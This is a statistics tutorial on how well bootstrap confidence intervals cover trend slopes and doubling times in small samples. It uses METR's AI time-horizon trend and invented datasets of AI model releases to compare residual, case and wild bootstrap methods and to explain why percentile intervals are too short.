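# How well bootstrap confidence intervals cover trend slopes and doubling times in small samples

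## Slopes, doubling times and what coverage means

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every month always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time. Analysts estimate doubling times by fitting a trend line to data, and they usually report a confidence interval, a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value at a stated rate. Many compute this range with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and repeats the estimate on each. Analysts often have only ten or twenty data points, and sometimes only six. With so few points, a range labeled "95%" can contain the true doubling time noticeably less than 95% of the time, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the analyst drew the new samples and turned the results into a range.

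One prominent trend of this kind comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trend is in AI models' time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the time horizon of each of 12 leading models and fitted a line to its logarithm against release date. They reported that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days.

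### The trend line and its slope

The base-2 logarithm of a quantity goes up by one each time the quantity doubles. On that scale steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, a log-linear trend:

log₂ H = a + b·x

Here H is the quantity, x is the date in months, a is the height of the line at month 0, and b is the trend slope in doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 0.25 doublings per month means a doubling time of four months. If the slope is fitted with natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope. In the METR data, the time horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings.

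Real points scatter around any line. The usual way to choose one is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. A point's residual is its vertical distance from this fitted line, while its error is its distance from the true line, which is unknown. The least-squares slope is also a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining each point to the centre of the data, where each weight is the square of the point's distance in time from the average date. AI models at the two ends of a trend therefore affect the slope far more than those in the middle.

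In an invented dataset, twelve AI models appear three months apart, from month 0 to month 33. The estimated slope is 0.25 doublings per month, which is realistic because the online analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a doubling time of about four months from a least-squares fit to a later version of METR's data. The residual standard deviation, which measures the scatter around the line, is 0.8 doublings, so a typical AI model sits a factor of about 1.7 above or below the trend. An analyst calculates it by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by n − 2, where n is the number of points, and taking the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to set two numbers, the height of the line and its slope.

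How far would the fitted slope typically stray from the true one if the same release dates came with fresh errors? The standard error estimates this. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where s is the residual standard deviation, xᵢ is each release date and x̄ is the average date. For the twelve AI models the average date is month 16.5. Their distances from it run from 1.5 to 16.5 months on either side, the squares of those distances add up to 1,287, and the square root of 1,287 is 35.9. Dividing 0.8 by 35.9 gives a standard error of 0.0223 doublings per month, about 9% of the slope.

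### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value, whatever that value may be. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) restates this definition, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

For a trend line, repeated sampling means keeping the same dates and drawing new errors each time. Suppose the true slope is exactly 0.25 and we draw ten thousand datasets with the same twelve dates. Each dataset gives its own fitted slope, residual standard deviation and interval. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain 0.25. The nominal level is the share the analyst states, usually 95%, and undercoverage means that the actual share is lower. Statisticians measure coverage this way in computer simulations,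 where they can set the true slope themselves, though the result has some error of its own. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial on such simulations, shows that 1,900 simulated datasets are enough to measure a coverage of 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point.

The tutorial also lists the usual causes of undercoverage. The estimate may be biased, its standard error may be too small on average or vary too much from sample to sample, or the analyst may have assumed a normal distribution that the estimate does not follow.

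The 95% describes how often the procedure would produce ranges containing the true value if it were repeated many times. METR's published range of 166 to 240 days either contains the true doubling time or does not, and Morey and colleagues call it a fallacy to read the 95% as the probability that a particular range contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that even the long-run interpretation holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

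A simulation in the tutorial shows that a procedure's overall coverage can differ from its coverage among samples with small or large standard errors. The simulation drew 30,000 samples of 30 normally distributed observations and computed a standard 95% interval for the mean from each. Overall coverage was 95.0%, but it was 91.5% among the third of samples with the smallest standard errors and 98.0% among the third with the largest. An analyst with one dataset cannot tell which third it belongs to, so the overall figure is the relevant one. Still, a sample that happens to show little scatter yields a short interval, and the estimate of scatter is less stable with twelve points than with thirty.

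Neyman originally required exactly 95% coverage. A looser standard is at least 95%, on the view that an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that misses too often. Hesterberg also requires the misses to be balanced. An accurate interval misses 2.5% of the time on each side, so one that misses 4% on one side and 1% on the other is not correct, even though the total is 5%. When a slope interval lies entirely above the true slope, every doubling time in the reported range is too short and progress looks faster than it is. An interval entirely below the true slope makes progress look slower, and a forecaster who relies on the range will care which error is more common.

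### The ordinary t interval

The textbook 95% interval for a slope needs no resampling. It extends the same number of standard errors on either side of the fitted slope. That number would be 1.96, from the normal distribution, if the analyst knew the true amount of scatter. Because the analyst has only an estimate, the interval uses a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, with n − 2 degrees of freedom for a trend line. With twelve AI models, there are 10 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.228. The standard error is 0.0223, so the margin is 2.228 × 0.0223 = 0.050 and the interval runs from 0.200 to 0.300 doublings per month.

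Taking the reciprocal of each end of the slope interval gives a doubling time of 3.3 to 5.0 months. As long as both ends are positive, the doubling-time interval contains the true doubling time exactly when the slope interval contains the true slope, so the two have the same coverage. The doubling-time interval is lopsided, reaching 0.7 months below the estimate of four months and 1.0 month above it, because the same change in slope changes the doubling time more when the slope is smaller.

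Under certain conditions, the t interval has exactly 95% coverage at any sample size and misses 2.5% of the time on each side. The true trend has to be a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The other conditions, listed in MacEwan University's open statistics textbook, include normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation at every date, and independent observations. Independence means that knowing one AI model is above the line doesn't help predict where the next one will fall. When these conditions hold, a bootstrap interval can't improve on the t interval's coverage, so the t interval is a natural benchmark for more elaborate methods.

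All of this concerns the slope of the true line. A range for the next AI model's time horizon is a prediction interval, which has to be wider, however many points went into the fit, because it must also allow for that AI model's scatter around the line.

### Two harder datasets

Published trends seldom have releases as evenly spaced as the twelve in the example, and some have fewer data points. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in their trend for 2024–2025 because only seven leading AI models fall in that period. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's early suggestion that progress had sped up was based on just six data points. The six-model version of the example keeps the slope of 0.25 and the scatter of 0.8 but stops at month 15.

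Halving the number of AI models nearly triples the standard error, to 0.0637, because the time span shrinks too. The multiplier also grows, to 2.78 with 4 degrees of freedom. *Confidence intervals and Significance Tests for Correlation and Regression* uses the same multiplier in a worked example, where a slope of 0.924 has an interval from 0.168 to 1.681. For the six AI models, the slope interval runs from 0.073 to 0.427, which corresponds to doubling times from 2.3 to 13.7 months. That range is a poor basis for a forecast, but it reflects how uncertain an estimate from six scattered points is.

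Other trends have unevenly spaced releases. Seven of METR's 12 AI models came out in 2024–2025, and the other five came out between 2019 and 2023. The uneven version imitates this pattern with releases at months 0, 14 and 40, then every three months from 48 to 72. It also has 12 AI models, with the same slope and scatter as before.

| | Running example | Six-model version | Uneven version |
|---|---|---|---|
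| Release months | 0, 3, … 33 | 0, 3, … 15 | 0, 14, 40, 48, 51, … 72 |
| Number of AI models | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Sum of squared distances from average date | 1,287 | 157.5 | 5,333 |
| Standard error of slope | 0.0223 | 0.0637 | 0.0110 |
| t multiplier | 2.228 | 2.776 | 2.228 |
| 95% interval, slope | 0.200 to 0.300 | 0.073 to 0.427 | 0.226 to 0.274 |
| 95% interval, doubling time (months) | 3.3 to 5.0 | 2.3 to 13.7 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
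| R² | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The uneven version has the shortest interval of the three because the formula gives a smaller standard error when the dates span a longer time. But most of that precision comes from two early AI models. The one at month 0 accounts for 46% of the sum of squared distances and the one at month 14 for another 24%. Without those two, the sum falls from 5,333 to 900 and the standard error rises from 0.0110 to 0.0267. An error of one doubling in the month-0 AI model alone moves the slope by 85% of a standard error, compared with 57% for the same error in the first AI model of the running example. The t interval remains exact if the errors are normal and equally large at every date, but not if early measurements are noisier than late ones, which is almost impossible to check with only two early points.

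### Checking a published trend from R²

Many published charts give no standard error but do print R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the fitted line accounts for. Together with the number of points, that is enough. XYZ Homework's *Mostly Harmless Statistics* gives two formulas for the t statistic of a trend line. One is the slope divided by its standard error. The other uses the correlation r, whose square is R²: t = r·√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)). Both give the same number for the same data, so an analyst can set them equal and turn the result upside down:

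standard error / slope = √((1/R² − 1)/(n − 2))

The running example has an R² of 0.926. The formula gives √(0.0796/10) = 0.089, and 0.089 × 0.25 brings back the standard error of 0.0223. The R² has to come from the fit to the logarithms, since a fit to the raw quantity has a different one. Multiplying the result by the t multiplier gives the margin of the 95% interval as a percentage of the slope:

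| R² | 6 points | 12 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | ±69% | ±35% | ±25% |
| 0.90 | ±46% | ±23% | ±17% |
| 0.95 | ±32% | ±16% | ±11% |
| 0.98 | ±20% | ±10% | ±7% |

Even with an R² of 0.90, a slope fitted to six points is uncertain by almost half its value. A published interval much narrower than the table suggests is worth checking, because either the resampling used something other than the points on the trend or the method tends to give intervals that are too short.

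### The bootstrap idea

The t interval relies on a formula for the standard error and on the normal curve, and the bootstrap replaces both with computation. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models in R*, trace the name to Bradley Efron's work of 1979 and explain the method by analogy, saying that the population is to the sample as the sample is to the bootstrap samples. A computer treats the twelve observed AI models as if they were the whole population, draws twelve from them with replacement, fits a new line, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the 10,000 slopes estimates the standard error. The range between their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles is the percentile interval, the most common bootstrap interval, which Hesterberg warns is too short in small samples. The new slopes centre on the estimate of 0.25, wherever the true slope lies, so the bootstrap measures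 the uncertainty of the estimate but doesn't improve it. More draws reduce the randomness of the resampling, but they don't make the twelve points more representative of the process that produced them. The analyst also has to choose between resampling whole AI models with their dates, as here, and resampling residuals around a line while keeping the dates fixed.

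## Three ways to resample a trend line

A bootstrap imitates repeating the study, so the analyst has to decide what would change from one repetition to the next. If the running example were repeated, the twelve AI models might come out on the same dates and differ only in how far each lands above or below the trend, or there might be different AI models with different dates. Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, proved that the bootstrap works for least-squares estimates in both situations if the sample is large and the resampling matches how the data arose. Freedman's example of fixed x values was precision weighing at the US National Bureau of Standards, where staff chose the weights and only the measurement error was random. For random x values, Freedman used a random sample of subjects from a population, with an x and a y for each subject.

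Residual resampling suits data such as laboratory weighings, and case resampling suits data from a random sample. The wild bootstrap, developed later in the 1980s, keeps the dates fixed but allows the scatter around the line to vary from date to date.

### Residual resampling

1. Fit the line to the n points. Record the fitted value and the residual at each date.
2. At each date, draw one of the n residuals at random, with replacement, and add it to the fitted value.
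3. Fit a new line to these n artificial points and record its slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.

The procedure may assign the residual from month 27 to the AI model at month 0, and it may assign the same residual to two dates. This makes sense only if the errors have the same distribution at every date and the true trend is a straight line. Under those conditions, the procedure imitates repeating the study with the same release dates and new errors, which is the kind of repetition the t interval also assumes.

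For a least-squares line, the spread of the slopes from residual resampling can be calculated without simulation. With unlimited draws, their standard deviation is √(Σeᵢ²/n) / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where eᵢ is the residual at date xᵢ. This is the textbook standard error with n in place of n − 2. The documentation of *maars* (2021), a package for the statistical software R, notes that residual resampling therefore reproduces the textbook variance in large samples and is wrong whenever that variance is wrong.

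Resampling raw residuals makes the slope's standard error too small, especially in small samples. Because least squares minimises the squared residuals, the points lie closer to the fitted line than to the true one. If the errors have variance σ², the squared errors add up to nσ² on average, but the squared residuals add up to only (n − 2)σ². The bootstrap standard error is therefore about √((n − 2)/n) times what it should be, which is 0.82 for six points, 0.91 for twelve and 0.95 for twenty. In the running example, raw residuals give a standard error of 0.0204 instead of 0.0223. Hesterberg calls this narrowness bias, and it is one reason percentile intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The simplest fix is to multiply every residual by √(n/(n − 2)) before resampling, which enlarges each by 9.5% for twelve points.

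### Leverage

One common factor gets the overall size of the residuals right, but some residuals shrink much more than others. How much depends on the point's leverage, which for a trend line is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. If a point with a leverage of 0.3 moved up by one doubling, the line at that date would rise by 0.3 doublings. The leverages of all the points add up to 2, so the average for twelve points is 0.17. In the running example, leverage ranges from 0.09 in the middle to 0.29 at the ends.

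Leverage is much more unequal in the uneven version, where the AI model at month 0 has a leverage of 0.54 and the one at month 14 has 0.32. A residual's standard deviation is √(1 − hᵢ) times that of the error, where hᵢ is the leverage, so the residual at month 0 is typically only 68% as large as the error. An early AI model can therefore be far from the true trend and still look close to the fitted line.

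The usual adjustment is to divide each residual by √(1 − hᵢ). Fox and Weisberg do this in their R software and then subtract the average of the adjusted residuals, following a 1997 textbook by Davison and Hinkley. Adjusted residuals, unlike raw residuals from a line with an intercept, don't always add up to zero. Freedman showed that not centring the residuals can ruin the bootstrap for fits without an intercept. For a trend slope, skipping this step is harmless because adding the same amount to every residual moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

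Leverage adjustment does not help if the true scatter differs between dates. Hesterberg suggests drawing each point's residual from points with similar x values, which is sensible in a large dataset. In the uneven version, the first three points are at months 0, 14 and 40, so the first two have no close neighbours to draw from.

### Case resampling

1. Draw n points at random, with replacement, from the n observed points. Each value keeps its own date.
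2. Fit a line to the drawn points, counting a point twice if it came up twice, and record the slope.
3. Repeat both steps many times.

Case resampling requires the points to be independent draws from a single population of date-and-value pairs, but it doesn't require equal scatter or a straight trend. If early measurements are noisier than late ones, case resampling preserves that pattern, whereas residual resampling destroys it by shuffling residuals across dates. Freedman therefore considered residual resampling inappropriate when the errors depend on the predictor, which here is the date.

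Repeated sampling is harder to imagine for a technology trend. Each repetition would involve a new set of AI models, with release dates drawn at random from the same population. Developers do choose when to release their models, but treating a date in 2019 as one random draw among many is hard to justify.

With twelve points, a resample has a (11/12)¹², or 35%, chance of leaving out any given point. A typical resample contains only about eight different AI models, some of them two or three times. In the six-model version, about 2% of resamples contain only two different AI models, and the line passes exactly through both. If those two are neighbours three months apart, their scatter alone can easily make the slope negative. About one resample in 7,800 contains a single AI model drawn six times, so no slope can be calculated. These unusual resamples matter because a 95% percentile interval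 depends on the most extreme 2.5% of slopes at each end.

Hesterberg has a similar worry about regressions with several predictors, where a resample may contain only one or two observations from a rare category and the software gives a wild estimate without a warning. Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, give an extreme example from Charles Darwin's data on matched pairs of maize plants. Their fit has 16 parameters, and only about 9% of case resamples contain enough information to estimate them all. The bootstrap standard error for the effect of fertilisation method is 1.66, compared with 1.22 from the standard formula. A trend line has only two parameters, so a resample rarely fails outright, but unevenly spaced dates cause a milder form of the same problem.

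In the uneven version, the AI model at month 0 is absent from 35% of resamples, and 11% contain neither of the two early models. That 11% start at month 40, so they estimate the trend over the last 32 months instead of the full 72, and their slopes are much less precise. The bootstrap distribution therefore mixes precise slopes from resamples that include an early point with scattered slopes from those that don't.

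### The wild bootstrap

1. Fit the line, record the fitted values and residuals, and divide each residual by √(1 − hᵢ).
2. At each date, toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep the residual's sign or reverse it. Add the result to the fitted value at the same date.
3. Fit a new line and record its slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Wu (1986), in *Jackknife, Bootstrap and Other Resampling Methods in Regression Analysis*, found that two of three existing bootstrap methods gave biased variance estimates, and proposed a general way of resampling residuals that still works when the scatter differs between points. Liu (1988), in *Bootstrap Procedures under some Non-I.I.D. Models*, worked out more of the theory of this method, which became the wild bootstrap.

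*Inference Based on the Wild Bootstrap* (MacKinnon, 2012) places the wild bootstrap's assumptions between those of the other two methods. The method still assumes that the true trend is a straight line and keeps the dates fixed, but it allows the amount of scatter to differ from date to date. In each resample, an AI model that was far from the line is again far from it, but whether it falls above or below the line is random.

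Random signs treat errors as symmetric about the line. A popular alternative, proposed by the statistician Enno Mammen, can preserve skewness. It multiplies a residual by −0.62 with probability 72% and by 1.62 otherwise. In *The Wild Bootstrap, Tamed at Last*, Davidson and Flachaire (2007) compared the two choices by measuring how often a test rejected a true hypothesis in simulations designed to be difficult. Most simulations had ten observations, one of them with a leverage above 0.9, and in many the scatter grew with the size of x. Random signs came about as close to the intended rate as Mammen's weights, or closer, even with skewed errors. An improved form of case resampling did substantially worse when the scatter was unequal.

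These results are encouraging for short trends, but they don't carry over directly to confidence intervals. The best version of the test draws its residuals from a fit that assumes the hypothesis is true, and an ordinary interval doesn't involve one. Davidson and Flachaire recommend testing a series of possible slopes and keeping those the test does not reject, which takes far more computation than reading off two quantiles.

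A second difficulty is that n coin tosses have only 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Twelve points give 4,096 sign patterns, ten give 1,024 and six give 64. With six AI models, 10,000 resamples just repeat the same 64 slopes. Since 2.5% of 64 is 1.6, each end of a 95% percentile interval depends on the one or two most extreme slopes. Every pattern also has an opposite, so the slopes are exactly symmetric around the estimate whatever the data. MacKinnon describes a remedy by Matthew Webb, who replaced the coin with six equally likely weights (±√1.5, ±1 and ±√0.5). Six points then have 46,656 patterns, although these still come from the same six residuals.

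High leverage is a more serious problem for the wild bootstrap than for residual resampling, because the wild bootstrap estimates the scatter at each date from the single residual there. In the uneven version, month 0 contributes 46% of the slope's variance when the scatter is the same at every date. If the AI model at month 0 lies on the fitted line, the wild bootstrap assigns it no error, and the standard error falls by about 27%.

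The size of the residuals also matters more. For errors with equal variance, the table gives the typical bootstrap standard error (the square root of the average squared standard error) as a multiple of the true one. These multiples can be calculated from the leverages alone.

| Method and adjustment | Running example | Six-model version | Uneven version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual resampling, raw residuals | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
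| Residual resampling, × √(n/(n − 2)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wild bootstrap, raw residuals | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Wild bootstrap, × √(n/(n − 2)) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Wild bootstrap, ÷ √(1 − hᵢ) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wild bootstrap, ÷ (1 − hᵢ) | 1.14 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

The stronger adjustment in the last row is also common. Davidson and Flachaire found it slightly better in their tests, but it badly overestimates the standard error from a short trend.

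An analyst who wants only a standard error can skip the coin tosses. MacKinnon points out that the wild bootstrap is then an expensive way to approximate a formula, the robust or "sandwich" standard error:

robust standard error = √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²fᵢ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where fᵢ is the adjusted residual. Case resampling approximates the same formula with raw residuals, though only roughly when n is small.

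### Fixed or random dates

Hesterberg accepts that data with random x values would normally call for case resampling, since a bootstrap should sample the way the data were drawn. But he makes an exception for information the analyst already has. The textbook standard error divides by √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and analysts use it whether or not the x values were random. In the uneven version, the analyst knows that this sum is 5,333. A resample without the two early AI models describes the uncertainty of a much less informative dataset than the one the analyst has. By this argument, the dates should stay fixed.

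Fox and Weisberg lean toward case resampling, even when it makes sense to treat the x values as fixed. Residual resampling imposes equal scatter on the artificial data, so any outliers, curvature or unequal variance in the original pattern disappear. They compared the two methods on data on the prestige of 45 occupations, using a fit that gives outliers less weight. The standard error for the effect of income was 0.179 with case resampling and 0.115 with residual resampling. A difference that large is a reason to look at the individual points before choosing a method.

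Unequal variance can make residual resampling understate the standard error of a short trend's slope. Suppose the AI model at month 0 has twice the scatter of the others, 1.6 doublings instead of 0.8. The true standard error of the slope rises from 0.0110 to 0.0169. Residual resampling, even after rescaling, typically gives 0.0117, because it spreads the extra scatter over all twelve dates. The wild bootstrap with the leverage adjustment typically gives 0.0148, which is much closer but still too low, and in any one dataset its estimate depends heavily on a single residual.

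The wild bootstrap handles unequal variance while keeping the dates fixed, so unequal variance alone is no reason to treat the dates as random. The deeper disagreement is about trends that are not straight. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) argue that the slope of the best-fitting line then depends on where the x values (here, the dates) happen to fall, so treating them as fixed leaves out a source of variation. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses that the problem arises only when the line is the wrong shape and the x values are random.

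Suppose, for example, that the uneven dataset has no scatter and the true trend rises by 0.15 doublings per month until month 48 and by 0.25 afterwards. The least-squares slope through all twelve AI models is 0.181, a doubling time of 5.5 months. Without month 0 the slope is 0.195, or 5.1 months, and without month 14 as well it is 0.234, or 4.3 months. Every repetition of this study gives exactly 0.181 if the dates are fixed, so the correct standard error is zero. If the dates are random, the slope varies from study to study even though every AI model lies exactly on the true trend.

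Buja and colleagues conclude that only case resampling, or the robust formula that approximates it, gives correct large-sample standard errors for such a slope. In their data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the case-resampling standard errors ranged from 0.61 to 1.80 times the ordinary ones, so the correction can either shrink or enlarge a standard error.

Davison and colleagues reject the conclusion. They think analysts should estimate the best line for the observed x values, which least squares does without bias. In their view, an analyst who sees an obvious bend should change the fit instead of putting a more cautious standard error on a line that doesn't describe the data. They also simulated datasets of 50, 100 and 200 points in which the curvature or unequal scatter was barely detectable. The robust standard error varied so much from sample to sample that the ordinary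 one was closer to the truth overall in every setting.

For ten to twenty points, keeping the dates fixed seems better. The guarantees for case resampling are for large samples, and a robust standard error that is erratic with 50 points is unlikely to be stable with twelve. Residual resampling with adjusted residuals is a reasonable default, and the wild bootstrap is a useful check if the early measurements look noisier. Case resampling is still useful as a warning. If its slopes differ sharply depending on whether the resample includes the first AI model, the analyst should fit the early and late stretches separately, because a single doubling time may not describe both.

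None of the three methods, as described here, allows for points that depend on each other. Successive AI models from one developer may share training methods and data, and so tend to fall on the same side of the trend. MacKinnon describes a version of the wild bootstrap for grouped data that gives all the points in a group the same random sign. With twelve AI models grouped by four developers, there would be only 16 possible sign patterns.

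## Why percentile intervals are too short

Every resampling scheme produces a list of slopes, which the analyst must turn into an interval. Most analysts choose the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the slopes. The method needs no formula, and Hesterberg recommends it for introductory courses even though it performs poorly in small samples.

### The percentile interval and its mirror image

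The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, uses the same two quantiles but reflects them about the estimate:

percentile interval: q₂.₅ to q₉₇.₅

basic interval: 2b − q₉₇.₅ to 2b − q₂.₅

where b is the fitted slope and q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the two quantiles of the bootstrap slopes.

The basic interval reflects the bootstrap slopes around the fitted slope because it assumes that the fitted slope differs from the true slope in the same way that bootstrap slopes differ from the fitted slope. If some bootstrap slopes are far too high and none are far too low, the fitted slope may also be far too high, so the interval should extend further down. The percentile interval extends further up instead. Hesterberg illustrates the difference with repair times for 23 telephone customers, which averaged 16.5 hours. The percentile interval for the mean is 10.1 to 25.4 hours, and the basic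 interval is 7.6 to 22.9 hours.

The percentile interval has no particular derivation, but it usually does better than the basic interval. In skewed data such as repair times, a sample with a low mean also tends to have little spread, because it contains few of the very long repairs. A good interval therefore has to reach well above the estimate, but the basic interval is longer below it.

For a trend slope with evenly spaced dates, the choice between the two intervals makes little difference. Residual resampling gives a nearly symmetric distribution of slopes, so the intervals almost coincide. The wild bootstrap's random signs make the distribution exactly symmetric, so the intervals are identical. Both are too short, for the same reasons.

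### Narrowness, the multiplier and random skewness

When bootstrap estimates follow a bell curve, their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles lie 1.96 bootstrap standard errors below and above the estimate. The t interval has the same form, but both its standard error and its multiplier are larger.

Narrowness bias makes the bootstrap standard error too small. For a mean, it is √((n − 1)/n) times the usual standard error. That is about 5% too small for ten observations, but the gap can be much larger when an analyst resamples within small groups. Hesterberg gives the example of a British government survey with two people in each group, where the bootstrap would have made the standard errors 29% too small.

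The multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the resampling treats the observed scatter as the true scatter. With twelve points on a trend line and normal errors, one dataset in ten underestimates the scatter by 30% or more, and with six points, one in ten underestimates it by almost half. The t interval's larger multiplier allows for these underestimates, but the percentile interval makes no such adjustment.

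Hesterberg calculated the combined effect for the mean of normally distributed data. The last column below follows from the miss rates.

| Observations | Bootstrap SE ÷ usual SE | 1.96 ÷ t multiplier | Misses on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% | 94.0% |
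| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 2.8% | 94.4% |

With ten observations, the percentile interval misses on each side almost twice as often as the nominal 2.5%. The multiplier accounts for more of the shortfall than narrowness bias does, so correcting the standard error alone isn't enough.

The table leaves out random skewness. Even when the population is symmetric, a small sample is usually skewed, and the percentile interval shifts towards the sample's longer tail. This shift is noise, so it makes the interval miss the true value slightly more often.

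*On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) compares the ordinary percentile interval for a normal mean with a version that draws new observations from a fitted normal curve. The fitted curve is always symmetric, so that version is affected by narrowness bias and the small multiplier but not by random skewness. With five observations and 5,000 draws, it covered the true mean 84.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate predicted in the table, while the ordinary percentile interval covered it 83.8% of the time. Random skewness and the other irregularities of resampling five values therefore lowered coverage by less than one percentage point. With 31 observations, the two coverage rates differed by less than a tenth of a point.

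In the same simulations, the percentile interval for five observations averaged 1.45 standard deviations in length. An analyst who knew the true standard deviation would need an interval 1.75 standard deviations long for 95% coverage. Wang and colleagues call it illogical that the bootstrap, which uses less information, should give a shorter interval at the same nominal level. The percentile interval is shorter because its actual coverage is below 95%, not because the method is more precise.

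### From a mean to a slope

A trend line has two fitted numbers instead of one, so narrowness bias is worse. With raw residuals, residual resampling shrinks the slope's standard error by a factor of √((n − 2)/n), and the percentile interval is approximately

b ± 1.96 × √((n − 2)/n) × standard error

This interval contains the true slope when the error in b, divided by the standard error, is between −1.96√((n − 2)/n) and +1.96√((n − 2)/n). With normal errors, that ratio follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Coverage is therefore approximately

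P( |t| < 1.96 × √((n − 2)/n) )

For twelve AI models the limit is 1.96 × 0.913 = 1.79, and a t variable with 10 degrees of freedom falls within 1.79 of zero 89.6% of the time. The table also gives the coverage after rescaling the residuals by √(n/(n − 2)), which removes narrowness bias but leaves the multiplier at 1.96.

| Points on the trend | Length compared with t interval | Coverage, raw residuals | Coverage, rescaled residuals |
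|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 76% | 88% | 91% |
| 12 | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| 20 | 89% | 92% | 93% |

In the running example, the slope interval shrinks from 0.200–0.300 doublings per month to 0.210–0.290, and the doubling-time interval from 3.3–5.0 months to 3.4–4.8. The change is hard to notice, but the interval now misses the true value about twice as often as it should at its stated confidence level.

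The two intervals differ much more in the six-model version. The t interval runs from 0.073 to 0.427 doublings per month, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 to 13.7 months. The percentile interval runs from 0.148 to 0.352, or 2.8 to 6.8 months. It appears to rule out a doubling time of more than seven months, although the data are consistent with more than a year.

The basic interval can mislead when it is calculated directly from doubling times. An analyst who takes the reciprocal of every bootstrap slope gets a percentile interval of 2.8 to 6.8 months, the same as from converting the slope interval. Reflecting that range about the estimate of four months gives a basic interval of 1.2 to 5.2 months, which leaves out the slow doubling times and includes very fast ones that even the t interval excludes. Calculating the basic interval for the slope first and then taking reciprocals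 avoids the problem.

Coverage falls further when the trend has more fitted coefficients. Hesterberg gives the general narrowness factor as √((n − p)/n), where p is the number of coefficients. Suppose an analyst suspects that progress has sped up and fits separate lines to the early and late AI models, pooling the residuals. With twelve AI models and four coefficients, the same calculation gives 85% coverage for each slope. This makes it easier to mistake a chance difference between the slopes for a real change of pace.

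The shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, the rate the statistician Peter Hall gives for two-sided intervals based on the normal curve when the x values are fixed. By the formula above, a percentile interval for a slope built from raw residuals needs about 55 points to reach 94% coverage, far more than most published trends have.

All these slope figures are approximations that assume independent normal errors with equal scatter, and bootstrap slopes that follow a bell curve. Evenly spaced dates help with the second assumption because skewness in the residuals cancels out. A high residual at a late date raises the slope by as much as the same residual at the matching early date lowers it. In the uneven version, the bootstrap slopes have about 0.36 times the skewness of the residuals, in the opposite direction. Chance skewness in twelve normal residuals typically shifts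 both ends of the interval by about a tenth of a standard error, which is small compared with the missing width.

Case resampling can give quite different coverage. Its residuals are also too small, which shortens the interval, but resamples with closely spaced dates give erratic slopes, which lengthen it. The net effect depends on the dates, so coverage has to be estimated by simulation.

### Why more draws do not help

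The slope calculation already assumes an unlimited number of bootstrap draws. As the number of draws grows, the two quantiles approach fixed values that depend only on the data, and the interval between those values is still too short.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of draws in their simulations for a normal mean:

| Draws | Coverage, 5 observations | Coverage, 31 observations |
|---|---|---|
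| 50 | 81.0% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 92.8% |
| 5,000 | 83.8% | 93.6% |

Using only 50 bootstrap draws lowers coverage by about three percentage points. Going beyond 100 draws raises it by less than one point, and with five observations coverage levels off well below 95%.

Using thousands of draws makes the reported end points depend less on luck. Hesterberg calculates that an analyst needs about 15,000 draws to be 95% sure that the lower end point cuts off between 2.25% and 2.75% of the full bootstrap distribution. He recommends 10,000 for routine use. With fewer draws, some intervals come out too long and others too short. The effects on coverage roughly balance, which he compares to tossing a coin to choose between a 94% interval and a 96% interval, but two people with the same data could report different ranges.

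In *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, Hall (1986) studied the theory of another kind of interval, the studentized interval, which divides each bootstrap error by its own standard error. This interval keeps its coverage advantage with any number of draws, B, provided the nominal level is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). Using fewer draws can make the interval longer.

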